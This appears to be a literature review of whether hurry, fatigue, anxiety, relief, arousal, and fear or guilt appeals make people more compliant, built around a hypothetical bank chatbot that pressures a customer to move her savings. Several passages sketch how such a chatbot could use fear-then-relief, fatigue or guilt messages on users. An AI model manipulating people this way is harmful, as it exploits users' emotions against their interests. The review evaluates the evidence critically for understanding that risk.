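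Time pressure seems to weaken the influence of adding a clearly worse option to a choice. People who find it hard to choose between two options often favour one of them once a third option appears that is clearly worse than it. For instance, an 83 per cent chance of $12 looks more attractive beside a 78 per cent chance of $10, even though the second gamble is worse in both respects and nobody should want it. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that people who can only estimate values roughly are right to use such comparisons as evidence. They note that these effects tend to shrink under time pressure. This may be partly because people have less time to compare the options. Adding a poor account to a bank's list to make another look better may therefore be less effective if the bank also hurries its customers.

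### True and false headlines

Studies of news headlines come closer to separating discrimination from response bias, because participants see both true and false items. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook asked participants to judge headlines quickly while keeping a pattern in memory, then to judge them again without either constraint. When people reconsidered, they believed fewer of the false headlines, but their belief in the true ones did not change. The results were similar whether or not a headline suited their politics.

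People who were rushed and distracted accepted more false headlines but did not reject more true ones. In signal-detection terms, they had a lower d′ and a slight bias towards answering "true". The experiment combined a deadline with a memory task, so it does not isolate the effect of time.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues calculated the two quantities separately in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022). They found that people under time pressure were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to call headlines true.

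Both studies found that time pressure makes people worse at judging headlines, but their results differ on whether it makes people more credulous. Only greater credulity, which is a shift in response bias, would support the claim that pressure makes people more likely to say yes in general.

### Hurry and refusal

In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues had participants play a game against partners who sometimes exploited them. Participants could then give up some of their own money to reduce their partner's. When they had to decide quickly, participants who had cooperated were less likely to punish partners who had cheated them, and they were more likely to do so when the experimenters made them pause to deliberate.

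In a third experiment, people who thought about their own interests punished cheats less than people who thought about fairness, so the effect of thinking more also depended on what they thought about. A customer who spends an hour thinking about the interest she is losing may become more willing to switch, but she may not if she spends that hour thinking about why the bank is so insistent.

*Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* used a distracting task instead of a deadline. Distracted participants cooperated less and were less likely to punish partners for cheating. Philippsen and colleagues note that they were also more inclined to punish partners regardless of their behaviour. Distraction made their punishments less discriminating, much as time pressure did to people's judgements of headlines.

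The ultimatum game more closely resembles a request. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If people were generally more compliant when they had less capacity to think, they would accept more unfair offers. Philippsen and colleagues list several experiments in which participants rejected more offers when their mental resources were limited, or fewer when they had to wait. Other experiments found no difference, and a few found the reverse. On this evidence, people who answer without reflection may well reject an unfair proposal.

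### Tired self-control

Other experiments test the effect of mental fatigue rather than time pressure. The theory of ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, and predicts that people who have just used some of it will do worse at the next task that requires it. Refusing a request might require self-control, in which case a chatbot could make users more likely to comply by tiring them first.

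Christian Wheeler, Pablo Briñol and Anthony Hermann tested the idea in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation* (2007). Some students first did a task that required self-control, then all of them read arguments for a policy they were likely to oppose. The students tired by the task resisted less, mainly when the arguments were weak. The task seems to have made them worse at recognizing weak arguments, which the other students could still do.

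In *Acts of Benevolence* (2009), Bob Fennis, Loes Janssen and Kathleen Vohs studied actual compliance with charitable requests. Fundraisers often make a small request or ask a series of questions before asking for what they really want. Fennis and his colleagues argued that responding to this first step uses up self-control, and that people then rely more on simple rules, such as returning favours or acting consistently. Their tired participants complied more when the request gave them such a rule. On this account, tiredness alone is not enough, because the request must also give people a simple reason to agree.

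Both papers depend on a theory that has since found little support in large replications. In 2010, a meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues put the average effect of depletion on later self-control at d = 0.62 across 198 tests. In 2016, Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a registered replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. It found an effect of d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues reported a further test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. Their main estimate was d = 0.06, and the data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of the size they had expected.

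Suppose 40 per cent of rested people agree to a persuader's request, and tiredness weakens resistance as much as it weakens performance in these experiments. An effect of 0.62 would then raise agreement to about 64 per cent, and an effect of 0.06 to about 42 per cent.

Roy Baumeister, who developed the theory, and Vohs made the reasonable argument that the tiring task in the 2016 replication was too weak. In the traditional version, people first practise crossing out every letter "e" in a text until it becomes a habit, then have to suppress that habit under a new rule. The replication left out the practice, so participants may have had little to suppress. This would explain why the replication found no effect even if the theory is correct.

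The objection applies less to the 2021 project, which Vohs herself led and which used two procedures. Its exploratory analyses gave the defenders some support. When no participants were excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and it was larger among people who said they felt more tired. Junhua Dang and colleagues ran another replication that year in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people and found a significant effect of 0.10. Depletion may therefore have a small effect, but it would be about a sixth of the size that researchers believed in when the persuasion studies appeared.

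These replications tested whether one act of self-control impairs another, and none of them measured persuasion or compliance. Tired people might still be easier to persuade for some other reason, such as not bothering to argue. But the older studies were based on the assumption of a strong depletion effect, and without it their results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### Hurried people and AI advice

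There is much less research on whether hurried people rely more on advice from AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology cases with AI advice, both with and without a time limit. The researchers measured reliance as how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's. Reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, an increase of a little under half a standard deviation.

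This is evidence of a real shift towards the adviser, because the same people worked under both conditions and differences between slow and fast people cannot explain it. But relying more on an adviser can be reasonable. A pathologist with less time to examine a slide has less to base her own opinion on, so she should give the AI's more weight if it is usually right. Only cases where the AI is wrong can show whether time pressure makes her trust it too much.

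*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, by Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024), looked at such cases, also with 28 pathology experts. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first judgement at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make their consequences worse. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in frequency.

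*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer to decide rejected the AI's advice more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Taking longer was therefore associated with a general reluctance to follow the AI rather than a better sense of when to follow it.

Nobody in that study faced a deadline, however, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Disagreement could have caused the long decision times, because a person who disagrees with the AI has to decide whom to believe, while one who agrees at once can answer quickly. The study also raised the stakes for some participants. They took longer to decide but, if anything, deferred to wrong advice more often. That difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that extra time alone protects people.

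### Which findings concern compliance

The cooperation experiments do not measure compliance, because players only learn how the pot works and no one asks them to contribute. Even if hurry makes people more generous in such games, a customer in a hurry might still refuse a bank's request to switch her savings, because switching is not an act of generosity.

The headline studies measure belief, and the experiments on information search and decoys measure choices that nobody urged participants to make, so none of them directly tests compliance. They are useful because they interfere with deliberation. They support the view that people who are short of time take in less information and make worse distinctions, which could make them more vulnerable to a dishonest request.

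Accepting an offer in the ultimatum game and following an AI's recommendation are closer to compliance, because a person accepts or rejects a proposal in both. Ultimatum game experiments give conflicting results. Studies of AI recommendations suggest that hurried people follow advice somewhat more, but the advisers in those studies had nothing to gain and didn't pressure anyone.

Of these experiments, only those by Fennis and his colleagues measured whether people complied with a request. The researchers found more compliance and attributed it to a depletion effect that later turned out to be very small or absent. Their experiments, like Wheeler's, tired people rather than alarming them. The other studies used real deadlines, so none of these experiments tested claimed urgency.

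## Experiments that induce anxiety or excitement before a request

Time limits and tiring tasks interfere with thinking but don't necessarily alarm people. In other experiments, researchers make people anxious, angry or excited before giving them advice, an offer or a request. Most of these experiments use incidental emotion, which gives participants no information about the decision they face. If they comply more, it can't be because they learned something useful, as they might from a closing date. The savings customer's alarm would be integral, meaning it would be about the decision itself, so these experiments only approximate her situation.

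### Anxious people and advice

The results closest to the popular claim come from eight experiments with 979 participants. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported that anxious people sought more advice, relied on it more and were worse at telling good advice from bad. Brooks's doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), reproduces the paper in full.

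In most of the experiments, participants first estimated something, such as a stranger's weight or the value of the coins in a jar, and earned a bonus if they came close. The researchers made some of them anxious, showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. They measured reliance on the other person as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

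If a participant guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and changes her guess to 161, she has given the advice a weight of 11/20, or 0.55. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. If she thinks the adviser knows as much as she does, she should give the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 102 students watched either a mountaineering accident from the film *Vertical Limit* or a documentary about fish. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the anxious students asked for advice, compared with 72 per cent of the others. Among those who asked, the anxious students gave the advice an average weight of 0.55, compared with 0.39 for the others. The advice was within 5 per cent of the right answer, so the anxious students were probably wise to use it more. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) had earlier found that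 gratitude made people more receptive to advice and anger made them less so, and that the more receptive people were more accurate.

In another experiment, which came closer to a request, 79 students tried to solve a maths problem that looked manageable but that nobody in a pilot study had solved in the three minutes allowed. Each student first received a handwritten note, supposedly from someone who had had more time, telling them which of five answers to choose. Of the 40 students who listened to the theme from *Psycho*, 27 gave the answer in the note, compared with 16 of the 39 who listened to Handel.

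Anxiety also seemed to make people less wary of poor advisers. In an experiment with 118 students, researchers told some that their adviser had been accurate 80 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent, but showed everyone the same estimates. Calm students gave the advice a weight of 0.34 when they thought the adviser was 80 per cent accurate and 0.11 when they thought the adviser was 50 per cent accurate. For anxious students, the weights were 0.56 and 0.60. In signal-detection terms, this resembles a bias towards accepting advice combined with a loss of the ability to tell good advisers from bad, which would leave people badly exposed to a dishonest adviser.

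Another 139 students learned how their adviser was paid. Calm students gave the advice a weight of 0.34 when the adviser earned money for the students' accuracy, and 0.15 when the adviser earned money if the students guessed too high. Anxious students gave it weights of 0.58 and 0.61 in the same two conditions.

The evidence that anxiety makes people worse at telling good advice from bad is less consistent than these averages suggest. Four experiments tested whether the gap between responses to good and bad advice was smaller among anxious people than among calm ones. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of them. It narrowly missed that level in the experiment on advisers' pay and in one where 189 students received reasonable, wildly high or wildly low estimates. In the pay experiment, the difference was significant when the researchers analysed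 only students whose first estimates were below the advice.

Gino and colleagues found evidence that anxiety makes people follow advice by lowering their confidence in their own judgement, rather than by stopping them from thinking. In one experiment, 122 people wrote about either an anxious experience or their usual evenings, then typed the ink colour of words such as "RED" printed in yellow. The mismatch slowed the anxious group by 8.33 seconds and the calm group by 3.85, so anxiety did interfere with processing information. But people relied more on advice when they had less confidence in their own judgement, not when the mismatch slowed them more. The researchers didn't vary confidence independently, so this evidence is only correlational.

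The anxious groups reported much more anxiety than the calm ones in every experiment. However, participants usually gave these ratings after making their decisions, by thinking back to the film clip or essay, so the ratings don't show how anxious they were while deciding. In the maths experiment in Brooks, the text also describes the anxious students as less confident, but their printed average for confidence is higher than the others' (3.62 versus 3.00). Someone may have swapped the two numbers.

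### The data behind the advice experiments

Neither of Francesca Gino's co-authors, Brooks and Schweitzer, can check such details against the data. Both gave information to Many Co-Authors, a project that collects information on the data behind papers Gino co-wrote. They agree that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and neither knows whether she was involved for the other three. The project's definition of involvement includes running a study from her survey account or managing the research assistant who ran it.

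Brooks never had the raw data for those five experiments. She once had them for the experiment with the 80 and 50 per cent advisers but no longer does, and she doesn't know whether she had them for the other two. Her co-author Schweitzer never had raw data for any of the eight. Neither now has the data needed to reproduce any of the published results, and the authors have not added a statement about the paper. For the 2008 paper on anger and gratitude, Many Co-Authors also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, and that Schweitzer never had the raw data and cannot reproduce the results.

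The project's record contains no finding that these data are wrong, and concerns about other papers by Gino don't show that they are. But the record leaves the results harder to verify than the effect sizes might suggest. The eight experiments agree, but they come from the same three researchers, so their agreement is not independent replication.

### Giving in or leaving

Brooks and Schweitzer also studied anxious negotiators, in experiments that did not involve Gino. Brooks reports that these negotiators made lower first offers than calm ones (an average of $8.36 versus $9.55 in one experiment) and ended up with worse deals. In a bargaining task, anxious participants also quit sooner, after an average of 19.2 seconds, compared with 24.8 seconds for calm participants.

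The last experiment in the series varied people's confidence as negotiators. Among those with average confidence, anxious participants quit after 14.2 seconds and calm ones after 24.1. Among those with high confidence, both groups stayed for more than 28 seconds. This is better evidence for the role of confidence than the correlations in the advice experiments, although it concerns a different behaviour.

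An anxious savings customer might therefore accept a worse rate than she could have got, or she might close the chat. If the bank recorded only customers who finished the chat, it would count those who accepted worse rates but not those who left.

### When the danger has just passed

*"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance* (Dolinski and Nawrat, 1998) reports five experiments, four in the field and one in a laboratory. In one, a Polish experiment with a fake parking ticket, drivers became more compliant once they discovered that they had nothing to fear. Dolinski calls this fear-then-relief technique an emotional see-saw in *Two for the seesaw*.

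*Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework* (2017) describes another of the original experiments, in which jaywalkers heard a police whistle, then found that no officer had blown it. Somebody then asked them for a donation, giving a real reason, an empty reason or no reason. Pedestrians who had heard no whistle seldom gave unless they learned who was collecting the money and why. Those who had just been frightened gave more readily when they heard any reason, even an empty one, and rarely asked about the collection.

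Dolinski argues that sudden relief leaves people briefly "mindless" because fear prepares them to deal with a threat, and when the threat disappears, they need a moment to work out what to do next. In 2002 he and three colleagues reported four further experiments in *Fear-then-relief, mindlessness, and cognitive deficits*. Relieved people took longer to detect emotions in other people's faces. When the researchers prompted them to think, their compliance fell to the level of the control group.

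These findings support the compliance link, since people who were thinking less complied more. They give much less support to the claim that alarm makes people comply, because drivers in the parking experiment who were still anxious complied less than those who were relieved. A chatbot could use the same technique by telling a customer that her account was frozen, apologising for confusing her with someone else, and then asking her to move her savings. The urgent message differs because it asks her to act while she still feels threatened.

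The 2017 paper, from Dolinski's own group, offers the additional explanation that relief leaves people confused and saying yes is a quick way to end the uncertainty. If so, the technique should work best on people who dislike ambiguity. The researchers first gave 120 students a questionnaire measuring this dislike. A woman then interrupted and asked half of them whether they had lost their wallet. After they had checked their pockets and seen that the wallet in her hand wasn't theirs, she asked them to help organise a university anniversary. She asked the other half for help without mentioning a wallet.

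More students agreed to help after the scare, and they offered more hours. The effect on hours was clear among students who disliked ambiguity and close to zero among those who didn't mind it. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant for the decision to help or not.

The researchers inferred fear from the way people searched for their wallets, without asking how frightened they felt. They replaced two students who stayed calm and two who suspected a trick. Replacing calm people only in the group that received the scare can make the groups less comparable, although four people are too few to explain a large effect. A more serious problem is that the woman had been honest and helpful in trying to return a wallet, and students in the other group had seen no such kindness. Liking her may have raised compliance even without fear.

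In a Dutch student thesis from outside the group, *There is More to Social Influence Techniques Than Meets the Ear* (Geertzema, 2007), the effect of the scare depended on the combination of the requester's body language and whether participants were in a thoughtful or mindless state. This fits the idea that thinking protects people, but an effect that appears only in certain combinations of conditions is harder to rely on than a general increase in compliance.

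### Excitement, losses and misleading advertisements

Many fraudsters excite their victims about a prize rather than frighten them. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) compared pleasant and unpleasant arousal in 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. Participants played eight rounds of a reaction game that the researchers had secretly rigged. One group lost a large sum early in each round and then gradually won money, to the sound of applause or a cash register. A second group won early and then gradually lost, to the sound of booing or a buzzer. A third group played in silence for little or no money.

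After each round, participants spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that US regulators had classed as misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. They then rated how much they believed a claim in the advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the product if it were available nearby and cost didn't matter.

In the main analysis, both the winning and the losing groups expressed a stronger intention to buy than the calm group, but they did not find the advertisements more credible. Arousal seems to have made the products more appealing without making people more likely to believe the claims, although the researchers didn't measure appeal directly.

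The main analysis left out everyone whose feelings had not changed as the researchers intended. That removed almost half of the winning and losing groups and left about 140 of the original 231 participants. When Kircanski and colleagues included everyone, the effect was weaker. They took this as a sign that arousal caused the effect, because people who hadn't become aroused should not show it.

Selecting participants by their arousal ratings could produce the same pattern. The researchers kept people in the winning and losing groups only if their ratings had risen by at least half a point, and people in the calm group only if theirs had risen by less. If some people raise their ratings on a seven-point scale more readily than others, this selection would keep them in the aroused groups and remove them from the calm one. Such people might also give higher ratings when asked whether they would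 buy something. The researchers found no significant differences in background characteristics between the people they kept and those they excluded, but they could not rule out differences they hadn't measured. They also describe the half-point threshold as fixed in advance, although they calculated it from the changes they observed.

The treatment was also fairly weak. In the first half of the game, the winning group's score for pleasant arousal rose by an average of 0.69, equivalent to moving up half a point on each of the seven-point pleasantness and arousal scales. By the second half, the average had fallen slightly below its starting level.

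Because every advertisement was misleading, the experiment cannot show whether arousal made participants worse at detecting deception or more willing to buy any product, even an honestly advertised one. Participants also risked no money, and stating an intention to buy something regardless of cost is very different from buying it.

Older adults in every group expressed more intention to buy than younger adults, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for mental abilities or reaction times. Stanford News' announcement of the study, *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, quotes a researcher as saying that younger adults did not show the effects of arousal, but the published analysis found no significant difference between the age groups in how arousal affected them. Other studies of age also conflict. *Spot the Scam*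 (2026) cites some in which older people were more susceptible to scams and others in which they detected scams as well as younger people did.

### Emotion and false headlines

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then had them judge headlines in a task like those in the time-pressure experiments. People with stronger feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, tended to believe more of the false headlines but not more of the true ones.

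People's ability to tell true headlines from false ones did not closely track arousal. It was worse among those who felt scared or excited, but not among those who felt alert, which is also an activated state. The researchers measured these feelings rather than inducing them, so some other difference between emotional and unemotional people could explain the results.

In four further experiments with 3,884 people, Martel and colleagues told some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason. Three of the experiments also had a group given neither instruction. On average, people told to rely on emotion rated false headlines 1.32 points above the bottom of a six-point scale, compared with 1.20 points for those given neither instruction. Ratings of true headlines did not differ significantly.

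Participants reported using more emotion when told to, but the instruction did not arouse them, and people can follow their feelings just as easily when calm. As with the similar instructions in the cooperation games, participants may also have guessed what the experimenters expected, as the researchers acknowledge. The fourth experiment, which recruited 1,175 people through a different online service, found no effect. Its participants followed the instructions less closely, which may be why. The researchers had preregistered all four experiments, but they replaced the planned analyses with ones they considered less prone to bias.

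*Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, a follow-up by Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, examined the emotions that headlines themselves provoke. The 998 participants chose icons to show what they felt about each headline. In the researchers' model, when participants felt an emotion, their odds of believing the headline were about 3.3 times as high for true headlines and 4.2 times as high for false ones. Emotion was thus associated with a strong tendency to judge headlines true and, to a lesser extent, with being worse at distinguishing true headlines from false ones. However, people who felt angry at headlines that went against their politics were better at telling true from false.

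However, believing a story could also cause the emotion, since someone who believes that a disaster has happened has a reason to be frightened. To find out whether emotion causes the errors, Bago and colleagues tried to reduce it. In a preregistered experiment with 1,007 people, instructions to hide their feelings or to read with detachment had no clear overall effect, though hiding feelings seemed to help slightly. In two larger experiments, with 3,001 and 3,032 people, the instruction to hide feelings showed no benefit.

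These large null results are evidence against a popular remedy for misinformation, but they are weaker evidence about arousal because the researchers did not check whether the instructions changed what people felt. In the larger experiments, they asked participants to behave so that an onlooker would not know they were feeling anything, and people can do that while remaining just as upset.

### How the main experiments compare

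| Experiments | Was the emotional state checked? | Outcome | Participants | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Anxiety and advice, Gino and colleagues | Yes, but mostly after the decision | Mainly estimates and answers, with bonuses for accuracy | 979 | Eight experiments by one team |
| Fear, then relief, Dolinski and Nawrat and later tests | In the wallet experiment, only by watching reactions | Donations in the street, promised help in the wallet experiment | 120 in the wallet experiment | Several experiments by Dolinski's group, mixed pattern in Geertzema's thesis |
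| Arousal and misleading advertisements, Kircanski and colleagues | Yes, after every round | Stated intention to buy | 231, about 140 in the main analysis | One experiment |
| Relying on emotion, Martel and colleagues | Use of emotion checked, arousal not induced | Belief | 3,884 | Four experiments, no effect in the fourth |
| Hiding emotion, Bago and colleagues | No | Belief | 7,040 | Early hint of a benefit, absent in two larger experiments |

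The studies with the largest samples measured belief and were not designed to induce emotional arousal. The fear-then-relief experiments came closest to measuring compliance, but participants received the requests after their fear had ended.

### Arousal or the particular emotion

Gino and colleagues also compared anxiety with anger in an experiment with 127 students. Anxious students relied on advice more than students in a neutral state did, and angry students relied on it less. This counts against a general effect of arousal. In line with appraisal theories, the researchers attributed the difference to certainty, since angry students were more confident in their own estimates and anxious students were less confident.

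The advertising experiment provides stronger support for an effect of arousal, because winning and losing money both increased the intention to buy. But Kircanski and colleagues did not ask participants which emotions they felt. They suggest that repeated losses may have made people angry and therefore more willing to take risks. If so, the experiment compared excitement with anger, and its results may not apply to fear.

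Arousal doesn't always impair thinking, either. In a separate series of experiments, Brooks had people tell themselves they were excited before a stressful task. They did better at public speaking, karaoke and maths than people who had tried to calm down. Brooks argues that this works because excitement and anxiety involve similar arousal, so people only have to change how they interpret it.

Research on risk taking also suggests that fear has effects of its own. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 68 samples with more than 9,500 participants. More fearful people tended to take fewer risks and judge risks as greater, with an average correlation of 0.22. Results varied widely between studies. The analysis included people who were already anxious as well as people whom experimenters had frightened, so not all of it is evidence of cause and effect.

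Anxious people can be both more willing to follow advice and less willing to take risks. In the coin-jar experiments, participants risked little by following a stranger's guess, and it offered them a way to reduce their uncertainty. A customer who transfers her savings to an unfamiliar bank could lose a lot of money, so anxiety might make her less likely to agree to the transfer.

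## Fear and guilt appeals across many studies

A fear appeal describes a threat to persuade people to take a recommended action. Examples include a lung cancer warning that urges smokers to quit and a message such as "You are losing money every hour. Move your savings now." A fear appeal arouses feelings about the decision itself, unlike most of the film clips and rigged games that experimenters use to induce emotion. Psychologists have tested enough of these messages since the 1950s, mostly as health advice, for meta-analyses to pool the results and estimate an average effect.

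### The average effect

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people. Those who saw a more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended than those who saw a milder one or none (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

That figure averages whatever attitudes, intentions and behaviour each study measured, and only behaviour bears directly on compliance. Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed each outcome separately, grouping messages by whether they stressed how serious the threat was, how likely it was to affect the reader, or both. The table gives the confidence intervals for d.

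| What the message stressed | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seriousness only | 0.06 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.42 |
| Personal risk only | −0.51 to 1.47 | 0.15 to 0.59 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| Both | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

The most common messages stressed only seriousness and had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed both changed behaviour, although many studies relied on what people said they had done.

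Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, objects that the 2015 analysis merged the three outcomes and did not report behaviour separately. The appendix to the 2015 analysis does report behaviour separately, but the widely quoted 0.29 combines all three outcomes.

The effects also varied across samples far more than chance would explain. In a 1966 study, 52 smokers moved 1.57 standard deviations away from the recommended behaviour, while a 2010 study of attitudes to a vaccine found a shift of 3.01 standard deviations towards the recommendation. Appeals for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, had about twice the effect of appeals for a lasting habit (0.43 versus 0.21). Moving savings is a single action, so the larger figure may be the better guide to the effect of the urgent message.

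More frightening messages were not reliably more persuasive. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison of strong and moderate versions, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. On average, the studies show neither the steady rise expected if more alarm meant more compliance nor the fall predicted by the inverted U. However, the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

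*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) covered intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. It found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and they share many studies.

Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the effect. Bigsby and Albarracín used a model that estimates how much more likely studies are to be published when their results are statistically significant, and corrects the average effect for this. The average was 0.25 before correction and 0.24 to 0.25 after. In the 2015 data, the average effect was 0.32 in 22 samples from dissertations and other sources outside journals, and 0.28 in journal articles. If journals had been rejecting disappointing results, the effect outside them should have been smaller.

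### From standard deviations to people

Suppose that 20 per cent of people would accept a request without a fear appeal. Tannenbaum and colleagues converted odds ratios to d by dividing their natural logarithm by 1.81, and the same formula works in reverse:

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × 0.29) = 1.69

odds without the fear appeal = 20 / 80 = 0.25

odds with it = 0.25 × 1.69 = 0.42

share who accept = 0.42 / (1 + 0.42) = 30 per cent

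A typical fear appeal would persuade about ten more people in every hundred. The confidence interval is 27 to 32 per cent, and the lower estimate of 0.25 gives 28 per cent.

The calculation assumes that a fear appeal shifts everyone's inclination to accept by the same amount, and that these inclinations follow a bell-like curve with the same spread in both groups. It also assumes that the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour applies to acceptance of a request, which overstates the gain if people act on only some of their intentions. The gain also depends on how many people would accept without the appeal. If only 2 per cent would, the same effect raises acceptance to 3.3 per cent.

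### Strong fear, little change

Road safety campaigns are a good test of whether fear itself produces compliance, because they often show graphic crashes. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. The messages had a large effect on fear (r = 0.64, or a d of about 1.7) but almost none on driving (r = 0.03, or a d of 0.06), and the effect on driving was not statistically significant. By the calculation above, a d of 0.06 would raise acceptance from 20 to 22 per cent.

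The contrast is not very direct, because only four of the 13 experiments measured fear, and only two of those, with 273 people in total, also measured driving. The experiments also measured driving indirectly, through stated intentions, speed in a simulator and responses to video clips. Still, they offer little support for the idea that fear leads to compliance.

Messages on other topics also raised fear more than they persuaded. In the 71 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues found a measure of fear, the messages raised fear by 1.00 standard deviation, more than three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

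The evidence on vaccination is more mixed. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 articles with 27,323 participants. Of the 38 studies that measured intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear appeals raised them. Four found a negligible or negative effect. In one of these, posters with fear appeals made Chinese adults less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine than posters without them. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake of the tetanus vaccine.

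Counting significant results is a crude way to combine studies, because a real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a small study. Many of the articles also compared "loss-framed" messages, about the harm of staying unvaccinated, with "gain-framed" ones, about the benefits of vaccination, and a loss-framed message may not frighten anyone. The review therefore provides little evidence about the size of any effect of fear, and almost none about compliance.

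### When people feel unable to act

Researchers disagree about whether fear appeals work in general or only when people believe they can do something about the threat. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that fear appeals work in nearly all the conditions they examined and backfire in none of them. Messages that reassured people about the remedy or their ability to use it had an effect size of 0.43, and messages without this reassurance still had an effect size of 0.21.

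Peters, Ruiter and Kok applied a stricter standard in *Threatening communication* (2013), and found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. Kok, Peters and colleagues argue in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances", and that people who feel unable to cope react defensively.

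An average can hide such a split. Suppose that 70 of every 100 readers feel able to act and 30 do not, and that 20 per cent of each group would comply without a fear appeal. If the message raises compliance to 35 per cent among those who feel able and lowers it to 10 per cent among those who don't, the overall rate is:

0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 10 = 27.5 per cent

A researcher who looked only at the total would report a success, even though the message backfired for almost a third of its readers. Those readers may be the ones a campaign most needs to reach. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff (2018) writes that sceptics argue, in part, that smokers have little confidence in their ability to quit.

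Teye-Kwadjo (2022), in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, goes further and argues that a fear appeal works only if people hold all the beliefs about threat and efficacy in Witte's model, and that they almost never do. If both claims were true, it would be hard to explain why fear appeals have a positive average effect on intentions.

Defenders of fear appeals can also point to messages that described the recommended action as difficult or ineffective. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.09 when the message called the action difficult, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23, and 0.23 when it called the action ineffective. If helplessness made people reject frightening messages, these averages should be negative. Saying that the action worked made fear appeals more effective (0.35 versus 0.18 without any such statement), while telling people they were capable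 of taking it made no clear difference.

The sceptics reasonably answer that the content of a message is a poor guide to what its readers believe. People probably know they can get a tetanus jab even if the message doesn't tell them so, and a confirmed smoker may still feel helpless after reading that quitting is easy. Few of the studies reported checking whether their messages had changed people's confidence.

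Individual experiments that varied efficacy have conflicting results. Tannenbaum and colleagues list an anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella, with 555 participants, in which stronger threats had no effect on intentions when the message offered little efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect when it offered more (0.81). In a study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the threat had its largest effect (1.42) on women who read nothing about efficacy, and no effect on those who read only that they were capable of exercising (−0.11). Each of those figures is based on 40 people, but the study is the only one in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection that varied the two kinds of efficacy independently and measured intentions or behaviour.

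One experiment would do much to settle the dispute. Researchers could recruit people who say they feel unable to act, show a threat to a randomly chosen half, and record what everyone does over the following weeks. If the threat increases compliance even in this group, the sceptics are wrong that threats work only on people who feel able to act. If it has no effect or reduces compliance, the average effect that the defenders cite comes from people who already felt able to act.

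Simpson raises the more practical question of whether fear adds anything to a message that calmly explains the risk and builds confidence. To answer it, researchers would have to compare that message with a frightening version containing the same advice. Either experiment would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 23 per cent. The 19 comparisons in which Bigsby and Albarracín could isolate the effect of efficacy information had 2,166 people in total.

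### Guilt

A guilt appeal is a message that people are letting someone down or falling short of their own standards. A bank's chatbot might write, "Your children are counting on these savings, and you are letting them lose value."

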